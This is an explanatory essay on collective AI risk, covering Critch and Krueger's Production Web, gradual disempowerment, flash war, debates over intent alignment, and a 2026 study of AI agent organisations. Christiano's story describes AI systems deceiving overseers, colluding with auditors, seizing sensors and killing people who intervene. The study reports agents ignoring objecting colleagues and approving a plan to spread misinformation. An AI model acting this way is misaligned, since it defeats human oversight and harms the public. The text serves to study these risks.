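In version 1d of the Production Web, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If all the factories keep working, and new ones start building the day after they are completed, the total is multiplied by six every day. One factory would become about 363 million after 11 days and 2.2 billion after 12. If each factory ran out of resources after one day, the number would be multiplied by five instead, and would pass a billion in about 13 days.

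Growth at this rate would soon run into physical limits. The Earth's land, including Antarctica, would provide about 15 hectares for each of a billion factories, but less than a fifth of a hectare for each of the 78 billion that would exist on day 14. If each factory contained 1,000 tonnes of steel, a billion would need a trillion tonnes, more than 500 years of current world production. If each used one megawatt, a billion would use about 50 times as much power as humanity does now. Critch allows for resources running out, but the daily rate leaves no time for opening mines, smelting ore, building power stations or moving materials to each new site.

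Distance would slow growth too. If factories can build only on neighbouring ground, those in the middle soon run out of room, and only those at the edge can add more. The number of factories then grows roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially. An edge advancing ten kilometres a day would take about five and a half years to reach the far side of the Earth.

Twelve days is therefore not believable for factories of ordinary size. But the definition of prepotence does not require a transformation to be fast. One factory becomes a billion after about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so the same increase would take about 700 years. A machine economy that doubled every year could transform the Earth within a human lifetime, but people would have years to stop it while it was still small.

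### General ability from a network of narrower agents

A machine economy would need a great variety of skills. These might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single AI system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind argue that general ability might instead appear first in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*.

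In such a network, agents pass each task to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it. If no agent can do the whole task, they break it into parts. The paper's example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could produce alone.

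Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to develop for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses tend to choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Shared communication standards allow agents from different developers to find and hire one another. If businesses can connect agents cheaply, the network may grow dense very quickly. If connecting them remains costly, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge. The change might also be sudden if somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks among existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise that a patchwork AGI had emerged.

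They also describe a weaker, hybrid form, in which the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work but hire people for specialised or physical tasks. This form might be quite powerful, but it would not be self-sufficient. The people doing the physical tasks would be essential, like the skilled workers in the robot industry, and could stop the network by refusing to work. But they would have to recognise what they were part of, and each might see only a small and harmless job.

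Part of the case for the hypothesis has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues argue that individual models have very uneven skills, and report that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). His definition of AGI covers most intellectual work people do with a computer, but not work in the physical world. If single models become general first, networks will not be needed to make up for their narrowness. Networks may still be able to do much more than any single model, because their members can divide the work and do it at the same time.

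### What large teams of agents could do by late 2026

In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. The agents proved that these equations can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took about 88 hours, and converting the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17. Almost 100 agents had already settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars".

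While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 48,000 tokens per message. They seem to have done most of their thinking separately and communicated relatively little, so they would probably count as thousands of systems under Critch and Krueger's test of operational separation.

However, the agents did not organise the project by themselves. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents. When the result on fluids without viscosity made Navier–Stokes look promising, the staff moved agents to it from other problems. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, including the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

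Anthropic organised a similar effort in biology, in which about 950 agents running on its model Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent then noticed that the DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme had a repeating pattern somewhat like the one in CRISPR, the system that scientists use to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* cites Anthropic's estimate that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but adds that the company's researchers had not determined what the sequences do.

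People also played an important part in this work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that scientists gave the agents their initial direction and carried out the laboratory experiments. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the agents were. In an interview that appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he told the New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. But Anthropic did not include the exact prompts in its report, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the scientists guided the search.

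In other projects, agents have needed very little direction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The operating system runs on a laptop and includes an installer, a login screen and drivers for the disk and network.

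Mollick's test of Fable 5.2 comes closer to an automated company. He asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, drew up a marketing plan and set prices. The test shows that a model can design a business and start making its product, but not that the business can make money. The business would also sell information to human customers, and would not help produce the computers and electricity it runs on.

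The machines still depend on people most for physical production. AI systems are improving quickly at controlling robots. The Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's description of real robots that used the model to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. But a machine economy would have to mine ore, make computer chips, build power stations and repair its equipment. None of these projects came close to that, and even the DNA search needed people for its laboratory work.

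Each large team of agents also had a single owner. OpenAI ran all the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic ran all those in the DNA search and the operating system project. Critch and Krueger call this arrangement single/multi delegation. One company could assign the tasks, pay for the computing, pool the results and end the project at any time. The agents in a machine economy would belong to many owners with different aims, and would have to find partners, agree on prices and settle disputes without one company in charge. The teams of 2026 are strong evidence that thousands of agents can work together on a hard problem, but much weaker evidence that agents with rival owners could build and run an economy.

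## Why would many owners create such a group if none of them wants it?

The large agent projects of 2026 each had one owner, who could end them at any time. Critch and Krueger doubt that this arrangement would last once a system became powerful. Their *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after one person or institution can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, other people will have reasons to seek a share of it, and its creators and their rivals will have reasons to build more like it.

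### From one owner to many

Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which this could happen:

- Outsiders, such as governments or investors, try to own or share control of the system because it could affect them so much.
- The creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have discussed the question if they were unsure of succeeding, and the disagreement becomes more serious once the system works.
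- The creators make copies and sell them.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce its abilities, out of curiosity or to make money.

Suppose a small company builds a program that runs a factory better than any human manager. The government demands the right to overrule it, and the founders argue over whether it should run arms factories. Meanwhile, the company licenses the program to 500 manufacturers, and two competitors release similar programs a year later. These systems now form a large group with hundreds of owners, although nobody set out to create that group.

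Critch told the Future of Life Institute that it is fanciful to expect a powerful system to remain the only one of its kind for long. Some people reply that the first developers should make their system powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building another. Critch accepts the logic but thinks the plan is crazy politically and socially. He would not worry about one of ten laboratories succeeding if all were looking for principles that would make all AI safe in combination, but if each were planning a safe takeover of the world, he would worry that one might wrongly believe it had found a way.

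The multiplicity thesis concerns incentives, so there could be exceptions. A company might keep its best model secret and use it only internally, but its founders could still quarrel, and outsiders who learned of the model could still demand a share or try to build their own. More importantly, the thesis predicts only that there will be many systems with many owners. It does not explain why the 500 manufacturers would let their programs develop into something none of them wanted, since they might be able to switch off all the programs tomorrow if they agreed to.

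### When nobody is responsible

Critch and Krueger classify the ways people might deploy a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) by asking questions about its developers. The first is whether any single team was primarily responsible for it. If not, they call the event *uncoordinated MPAI development*, or Type 1a. Their later questions, about whether the team recognised the danger and whether it released the system on purpose, make little sense when there is no team whose knowledge or intentions can be examined.

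Critch and Krueger give the example of Group A's system, which becomes prepotent by learning a missing ability from Group B's open-source algorithm. Both groups might have tested their own work carefully, with Group A correctly finding that its system lacked the ability and Group B correctly finding that its algorithm did nothing dangerous by itself. Only somebody who examined the two together could have discovered the danger. Even then, Critch and Krueger point out, some members of each group might foresee the outcome and carry on because their group still had reasons to. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon for the sake of their own economies, and warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in the same way.

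Owners can create such a group even if they all understand the danger. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies can save $5 million a year by removing the last human check on its AI systems. Each removal makes the systems as a whole a little harder to stop, which adds $20 million a year in expected losses, shared equally among the companies. A company that removes its check gains $5 million and bears only $20,000 of the resulting loss, so it is $4.98 million better off whatever the others do. But if they all remove their checks, each gains $5 million and loses $20 million, which leaves it $15 million a year worse off than if they had all kept them.

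A company that kept its check while the others removed theirs would do even worse, losing almost $20 million. All 1,000 companies would benefit from a binding agreement to keep the checks, and a fine of more than $4.98 million a year would be enough to enforce it. Without an agreement, they will probably create a group of systems that none of them wants.

Critch and Krueger classify the machine economy as Type 1a because nobody would be responsible for the economy as a whole. The owner of an automated mine, for example, would be responsible only for the mine. They classify the displacement of human workers that leads up to it separately, as a hazardous social condition, which is a condition that makes a disaster more likely but is not itself a disaster.

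In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch describes Type 1a as diffusion of responsibility and says that the most likely risks mostly belong to it. He adds that these risks are hard to define and that he does not know how to solve them. He says that if a whole economy creates a system, it may be meaningless to ask whether the system did what its creators wanted, because they may all have wanted different things. His ranking is a personal judgement from 2020, and he gives no figures to support it.

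### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch later proposed a more general explanation. A *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) is a process among many agents that tends to continue no matter which of them carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may take the lead and choose the way at different times. Someone who wants to keep one walker out of the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave the group.

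Critch suspects that some routes to human extinction are similar. Shutting down or aligning a particular company or AI system might not be enough to block them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. Suppose a regulator closes the most automated haulage company in a country. Its customers still need deliveries, and the cheapest remaining companies are probably the next most automated, so a year later the industry might be as automated as before. AI systems replace one another in much the same way, but here people do the replacing.

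Critch offers two explanations for human extinction in his Production Web stories, in which automated companies gradually take over the economy. One is that many agents caused it by their combined behaviour, with none primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure to produce more gradually took control away from people and then led to their extinction. Critch thinks both explanations can be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving all the agents a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

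A robust process probably has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat is part of one, since it turns on the heating when a room gets cold, no matter who opened the window. In the Production Web, competition makes the corrections. A company that is slow to automate loses customers until it catches up or closes. Machines end up doing the work, whichever jobs companies automate first. Critch cautions against treating such a process as an agent, because nobody needs to be aiming at the result.

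Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, expanded on it in comments posted as tkgilbert. In this kind of process, he argued, roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. So it is more useful to ask about the market's structure than about any one firm: whether it has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Gilbert thinks the most likely route to disaster is a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

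Showing that something is a RAAP is much harder than calling it one after the fact. Critch wrote his stories to reach the same ending through different events, so the shared ending is not evidence about real economies. Better evidence would come from real cases in which different agents filled the roles and the result was the same. Critch treats a race to the bottom on AI safety standards as a RAAP, but he also cites policy research showing that competition has sometimes pushed standards up or towards the middle. He accepts that some RAAPs are good, and he supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks.

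### Flash war

Critch also gives an example from outside the economy, a flash war that starts with a malfunction in the AI one country uses to monitor its rival's weapons. Neither country wants the war, but each threatens to annihilate the other in the hope of preventing an attack, and neither feels safe giving up its threat alone. According to Critch, the same robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), in which countries deter major threats with major threats, underlies the war whether machines retaliate automatically or people retaliate under public orders.

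The war could also be called an accident, and Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. If each country's system had a 1% chance per year of a false alarm that started a war, the chance of war within 50 years would be about 63%. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would lower that to about 10%. But the countries could also withdraw their threats of immediate annihilation, and then a false alarm might lead only to a diplomatic crisis. Critch relates this to what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call *structural risk*, which comes from the relationship between the parties, in this case countries that distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

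However, who fills a role can matter a great deal. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A machine programmed to retaliate, or an officer who followed the rules more strictly, might have started a war. The flash war is therefore less agent-agnostic than Critch's two versions suggest, at least while people have time to use their judgement. Critch notes that a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene.

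### Would people coordinate in time?

Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic, a pessimistic and a precautionary view of this question. On the optimistic view, people with powerful AI systems that were not yet prepotent could use ordinary politics to keep them safe. They could agree never to build prepotent AI, or to build it only in a form that humanity would survive.

The main evidence for this view is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the treaty 14 years later, in 1987. It came into force in 1989 (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Critch and Krueger also mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that governs the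 internet's technical standards by "rough consensus and running code".

The treaty is relevant because it addressed a problem like that of the 1,000 companies. Each refrigerator did very little harm, and nobody who bought one wanted to damage the ozone layer. But CFCs were easier to deal with than a group of AI systems might be. Relatively few companies made them, and manufacturers could develop substitutes, which reduced the gain from breaking the rules. CFCs also could not make more of themselves. A group of AI systems that doubled in size every year would grow more than 16,000-fold in the 14 years governments took to sign the treaty.

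To support the pessimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the First World War, in which generals had not adapted their tactics to weapons such as the machine gun, and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, which involved the trading algorithms of competing firms. They also imagine that, in ten years' time, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance very quickly, since 14 years of negotiation would allow as much thinking as 14,000 years do now. But polluting industries could ruin the environment if they were the ones that sped up most, and many people might try to seize power while society was changing so fast. AI systems that serve their individual owners well might have a similar effect.

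Critch and Krueger offer a precaution rather than a prediction. They argue that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear, and conclude that it is wise to study the problems of many owners with many AI systems in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. Critch also told the Future of Life Institute that companies cannot sell a powerful AI system that does not do what its users want. Once researchers solve that problem, he said, the technology will spread through the economy, leaving little time to work out how all the systems should interact.

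This is a good argument for starting early, even for people who think coordination will probably succeed. How much effort they should spend depends on how likely failure is, and the historical examples are too few and too different from AI to determine that likelihood.

### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger (2025), give the fullest later account of how people might lose control without anybody intending it, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people both because people have some explicit control over them, for example as voters and consumers, and because institutions need people to do their work. AI could weaken both influences by replacing human labour and thought.

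In the economy, companies would replace their workers with AI systems, and then the managers who decide what to produce. People would earn a smaller share of income, so their spending would have less effect on what companies made. In culture, AI systems would produce more of the news, stories and arguments that people come across. The most successful material might be whatever best exploited human weaknesses.

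The state would depend less on its citizens. A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content, because a general strike would soon leave it short of money. If those taxes provided only 2% of revenue and automated companies provided most of the rest, the government could ignore a strike. It would also have less to fear from unhappy soldiers or officials if AI systems had taken over their work.

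These changes could reinforce one another. Automated companies could spend part of their income on lobbying and on media that make automation seem normal. Voters might then accept laws that favour the companies, which would increase the companies' income. This could happen without anyone wanting humanity to lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes a related possibility. People who work with AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than work done without AI. If they were also more efficient, they would outcompete everyone else, and important economic and cultural work might increasingly depart from human values.

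*Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that competition and coordination failures could cause gradual disempowerment even if every AI system followed its user's intentions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. It adds that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no designed control loop. If Critch is right that competition acts as a control loop favouring automation, people who want to reverse the process start at a disadvantage.

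The process would also be difficult to prevent at its source. Chin points out that it starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which people generally want. Most risk management would therefore have to happen later, as society adopts the technology.

### What the gradual accounts leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and say little about people who notice what is happening, organise and resist. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent union action against the use of AI in creative industries. He argues that the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

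He also doubts that disempowerment would happen evenly across the world. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and gives workers stronger protection, while the Communist Party of China can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

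A simple model shows how much depends on resistance. Let A be the share of influence over society that people have lost to AI systems, from 0 to 1, and let t be the time in years. Suppose that, without resistance,

dA/dt = 0.2A(1 − A).

However small A is at first, it eventually approaches 1. Now suppose that resistance takes back 15% of the lost share each year:

dA/dt = 0.2A(1 − A) − 0.15A.

A then settles at 0.25, and people keep three-quarters of their influence. If they took back more than 20% a year, A would fall to zero. This supports Jedlička's objection, since leaving resistance out of the model can change its prediction from a limited loss to a total one.

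However, resistance might weaken as people lose influence. Suppose it would take back 30% a year at full strength, but needs both the power to strike and the power to vote, and each of these shrinks in proportion to 1 − A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.2A(1 − A) − 0.3A(1 − A)².

If A is below one-third, resistance succeeds and A falls to zero, but above one-third resistance fails and A rises towards 1, even though people are just as determined as before. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure A. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar scale from 0 to 1 for human agency and acknowledge that the scale does not show how influence is distributed among people.

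Jedlička's own examples suggest that the weakening is real. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

Differences between countries offer more protection. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts not all failing in the same way. A country that kept its own skilled workers and independent institutions could help others recover. But competition could reduce these differences, as it does in one version of the Production Web. Conflict over AI might not restore human control either. Jedlička expects that it could be violent and set states against each other, which might make a flash war more likely.

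This critique makes a smooth, worldwide decline without serious opposition hard to believe. But the underlying mechanism still holds, because people do lose leverage over institutions that no longer need them. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that people still disagree about how serious the danger is. The critique makes the timing of resistance more important, since people who wait until the harm is obvious may already have lost the means to resist.

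### Unstoppable, or merely not stopped?

Under the unanimity clause, a group of AI systems is prepotent only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. The accounts differ on this point:

| Account | What people could do if they all agreed | Is the group prepotent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 companies remove their human checks | Restore the checks, as long as the systems can still be switched off | No |
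| Group A's system learns from Group B's algorithm | Nothing that would stop it | The single system is, so this is not collective prepotence |
| A machine economy becomes self-sufficient | Stop it while it is small, but perhaps not once it is large and well defended | Yes, if it reaches that stage |
| Flash war with automatic retaliation | Disconnect the weapons before the malfunction, but not undo the war | Yes, once people can no longer halt the war |
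| Flash war in which people retaliate | Refuse to fire | No, because people make the final decision |
| Gradual disempowerment | It depends on whether the machines still obey anyone | Only in some versions |

The Production Web stories all end with companies that people cannot stop, although people could have stopped them at first. In the version where a shutdown would mean civil war, the people who depend on the companies would side with the governments if everybody agreed to the shutdown, so at that stage the story may describe only a failure to coordinate. It becomes a story about prepotence when the companies can defend themselves without human help, or when people can no longer survive without them.

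Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. An uprising might be unrealistic because people disagree or fear the police, even though it would succeed if everyone joined. Such a society would be disempowered, but the AI systems helping to run it would not be prepotent.

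Suppose AI systems control the police and the army. If the systems still obey human officials and all of humanity agrees to stop them, those officials can order them to stand down. If the systems obey nobody, agreement may not help, and they could be prepotent. They could also be prepotent while obeying every order, if people could not survive switching them off.

A group of AI systems could cause human extinction without being prepotent, if people could always have stopped it but never agreed to do so. A group can also become prepotent during years of disagreement, if the systems multiply or people come to depend on them.

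## Would it help to align every system or to have rivals check one another?

People who doubt that individually stoppable AI systems could become unstoppable together tend to argue that a group should be safe if every system in it has *intent alignment*, meaning that the system tries to do what its user or owner wants, or that systems with rival owners will keep one another in check.

### The dispute over the Production Web

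Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the first argument in 2021 in the comments on Critch's Production Web stories. In those stories, competitive pressure drives companies to automate themselves and eventually use up what people need to live. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, trade with one another and reinvest most of their income. But he said a company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders would do the same, and he asked when it would start acting against their interests. He argued that competition explains why companies produce a great deal but does not determine what their owners do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, he argued, faithful systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories, and an automated chief executive would tell the board what was going wrong.

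Christiano doubted that companies could gain much by ignoring human needs. He imagined an investor who saves 95% of income when the average is 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to savings, the share falls by only about 31%, and the investor ends up almost 7,000 times richer than at the start. On these figures, people could spend five times as much of their income as their rivals do and still keep most of their influence for a very long time.

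Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, an automated chief executive might meet the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to decide more on its own. It warns that it will then serve them less well, but they go ahead because they have to keep up with other companies. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating so much. Critch called this a failure of bargaining and pointed to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He also warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, because small errors can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

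Christiano answered that Critch had described a misaligned system. An AI system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is, in his view, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The two men therefore disagreed partly about what counts as misaligned. Another participant suggested a more practical difference, over how much work the board's checks take. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, a board that skips the check is giving in to competition, and reducing the competition makes sense. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the main problem is technical, as Christiano thinks.

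Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether automated companies would cooperate unusually well. Critch suggested that organisations with simple goals, such as producing more, can reach agreements more easily than those with complicated human values, and might therefore win. Christiano asked for an example and said that an American factory that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so he saw no reason for competition to favour it. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But Christiano had already pointed out that such companies would face the same bargaining problems as anyone else, and the two men did not settle the matter.

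### A disaster in which every machine is misaligned

Soon after Critch published his stories, Christiano posted one of his own. In it, AI systems run factories, invest money and plan for war in ways that people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People respond by installing more sensors and penalising any deception they later discover. This works for years, but the AI systems also build and maintain the sensors. Eventually the systems seize the cameras and data centres, replace the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

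Christiano says that every machine in this story is misaligned, because each one tries to make things look good in hindsight. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of what the others do. The group is dangerous because its members share a flaw. People also fail to coordinate. For some time they could still shut down all the machines, but a country that shut down only its own would become militarily irrelevant. The machines are not prepotent at that stage, because people could stop them by agreeing to.

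Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories in a newsletter on alignment research, thought that each depends on both kinds of failure. He argued that the stories would no longer be very plausible if people made either kind much less severe. Critch agreed, but the two differed over where more research would help most. Shah guessed that it would help most with intent alignment. Critch thought that companies already had strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want, so new researchers would achieve more by working on bargaining among many owners and systems. Christiano objected that companies might try hard to make AI do what they want and still fail.

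### One hundred faithful systems

Critch asked his critics how they knew the machines in his stories were misaligned, and whether they were inferring it from the bad ending. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if any harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. Großmann recommends specifying in advance what a system should be aligned with.

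Suppose, then, that 100 firms each have an AI system whose only task is to maximise its owner's profit. A certain action, such as pumping more water from a shared underground reserve, earns a firm 10 but costs every firm 0.2, including the one that takes it. If k firms take the action, each of them ends up with 10 − 0.2k, and each of the others ends up with −0.2k:

| Firms that take the action | Result for each firm that takes it | Result for each firm that does not |
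|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +9.8 | −0.2 |
| 49 | +0.2 | −9.8 |
| 100 | −10 | – |

Each firm gains 9.8 by acting, whatever the others do, just as each of the 1,000 companies gained by removing its human checks. Every faithful system therefore takes the action, without misunderstanding or disobeying its owner, and every firm ends up 10 worse off than if none had acted.

The example shows that perfect intent alignment does not guarantee a good result for the owners, even by their own standards. However, it assumes that the systems can only choose whether to pump. Real faithful systems could also warn their owners about the loss and help them negotiate. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that people could ask faithful but uncooperative AI systems to design cooperative ones. Kosoy added that the question needs much more research.

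### When faithful advisers would help

The advisers could propose a contract that takes effect only if all 100 firms sign it. A firm that refuses ends up with −10, because everyone will then pump, while a firm that signs can expect 0, so each owner has a good reason to sign. But once the contract is in force, a firm could gain 9.8 by secretly breaking it. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, a fine would have to exceed 19.6 to deter cheating. AI could make such a contract much cheaper to write and enforce.

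A partial agreement would achieve less. If 51 firms stop pumping and 49 continue, each of the 51 loses 9.8 instead of 10 while the 49 make a small profit, so most owners would prefer to be among the 49.

Governments can help because they take more of the losses into account than individual firms do. If 60 of the firms are in one country, each action by a local firm earns that country 10 and costs it 12, so its government has reason to ban the action even without a treaty. A country with the other 40 firms loses only 8 from each action and would need another incentive to ban it.

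Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, made an argument of this kind against the Production Web. A few powers, chiefly China and the United States with its allies, account for a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and they can regulate companies. Faithful AI advisers would tell these powers' political leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman thought that governments would then respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have to climate change. He acknowledged that the situation could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before the powers could prevent it. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would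 give up control of AI step by step until humanity died out.

The advisers' help is most likely to be enough when the owners bear most of the harm. Suppose that each action costs every firm only 0.05 and costs people who own no firm a total of 15. When all 100 firms take the action, each owner makes a profit of 5, so the owners together gain 500 while everybody else loses 1,500. A faithful adviser has no reason to propose a contract, because its owner is doing well. Everybody else would have to stop the firms through the government, and might no longer have much influence over it if it depended on the firms for revenue.

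An adviser can also be faithful but wrong. One participant in the discussion imagined a version of Critch's flash war in which military AI systems sincerely advise both governments to make the threats that lead to it. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger. The first participant was less sure that leaders would notice if it failed to, because they might assume that a system that is excellent at most things can also forecast this danger.

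Negotiating an agreement can take too long, even when it is a good idea. If the firms can empty the reserve in six months and it takes a thousand years to refill, a contract that takes a year to negotiate will not save it. Similarly, a group of AI systems might become prepotent while its owners are still negotiating.

### Does alignment carry over from the members to the group?

In November 2026, Großmann went further and argued that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned. People would have to establish alignment again for the group, and again for the society it operates in. Part of the evidence is a finding that organisations of AI agents achieve business goals better than a single agent but perform worse on ethical criteria.

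That finding comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal a real lender had pursued through discrimination. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the false articles attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the lowest cost.

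In the consulting tasks, the agents in each organisation had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and emailed one another. An AI grader then scored each proposal from 0 to 1 for its business value and for how well it followed ethical principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored about 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused the work more often, which explains part of the difference, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when the researchers left out refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave those from organisations lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

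The records of the agents' work suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended not to consider ethics at all, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole problem. When some agents did object, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Having agents review each other's work did not help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the plan.

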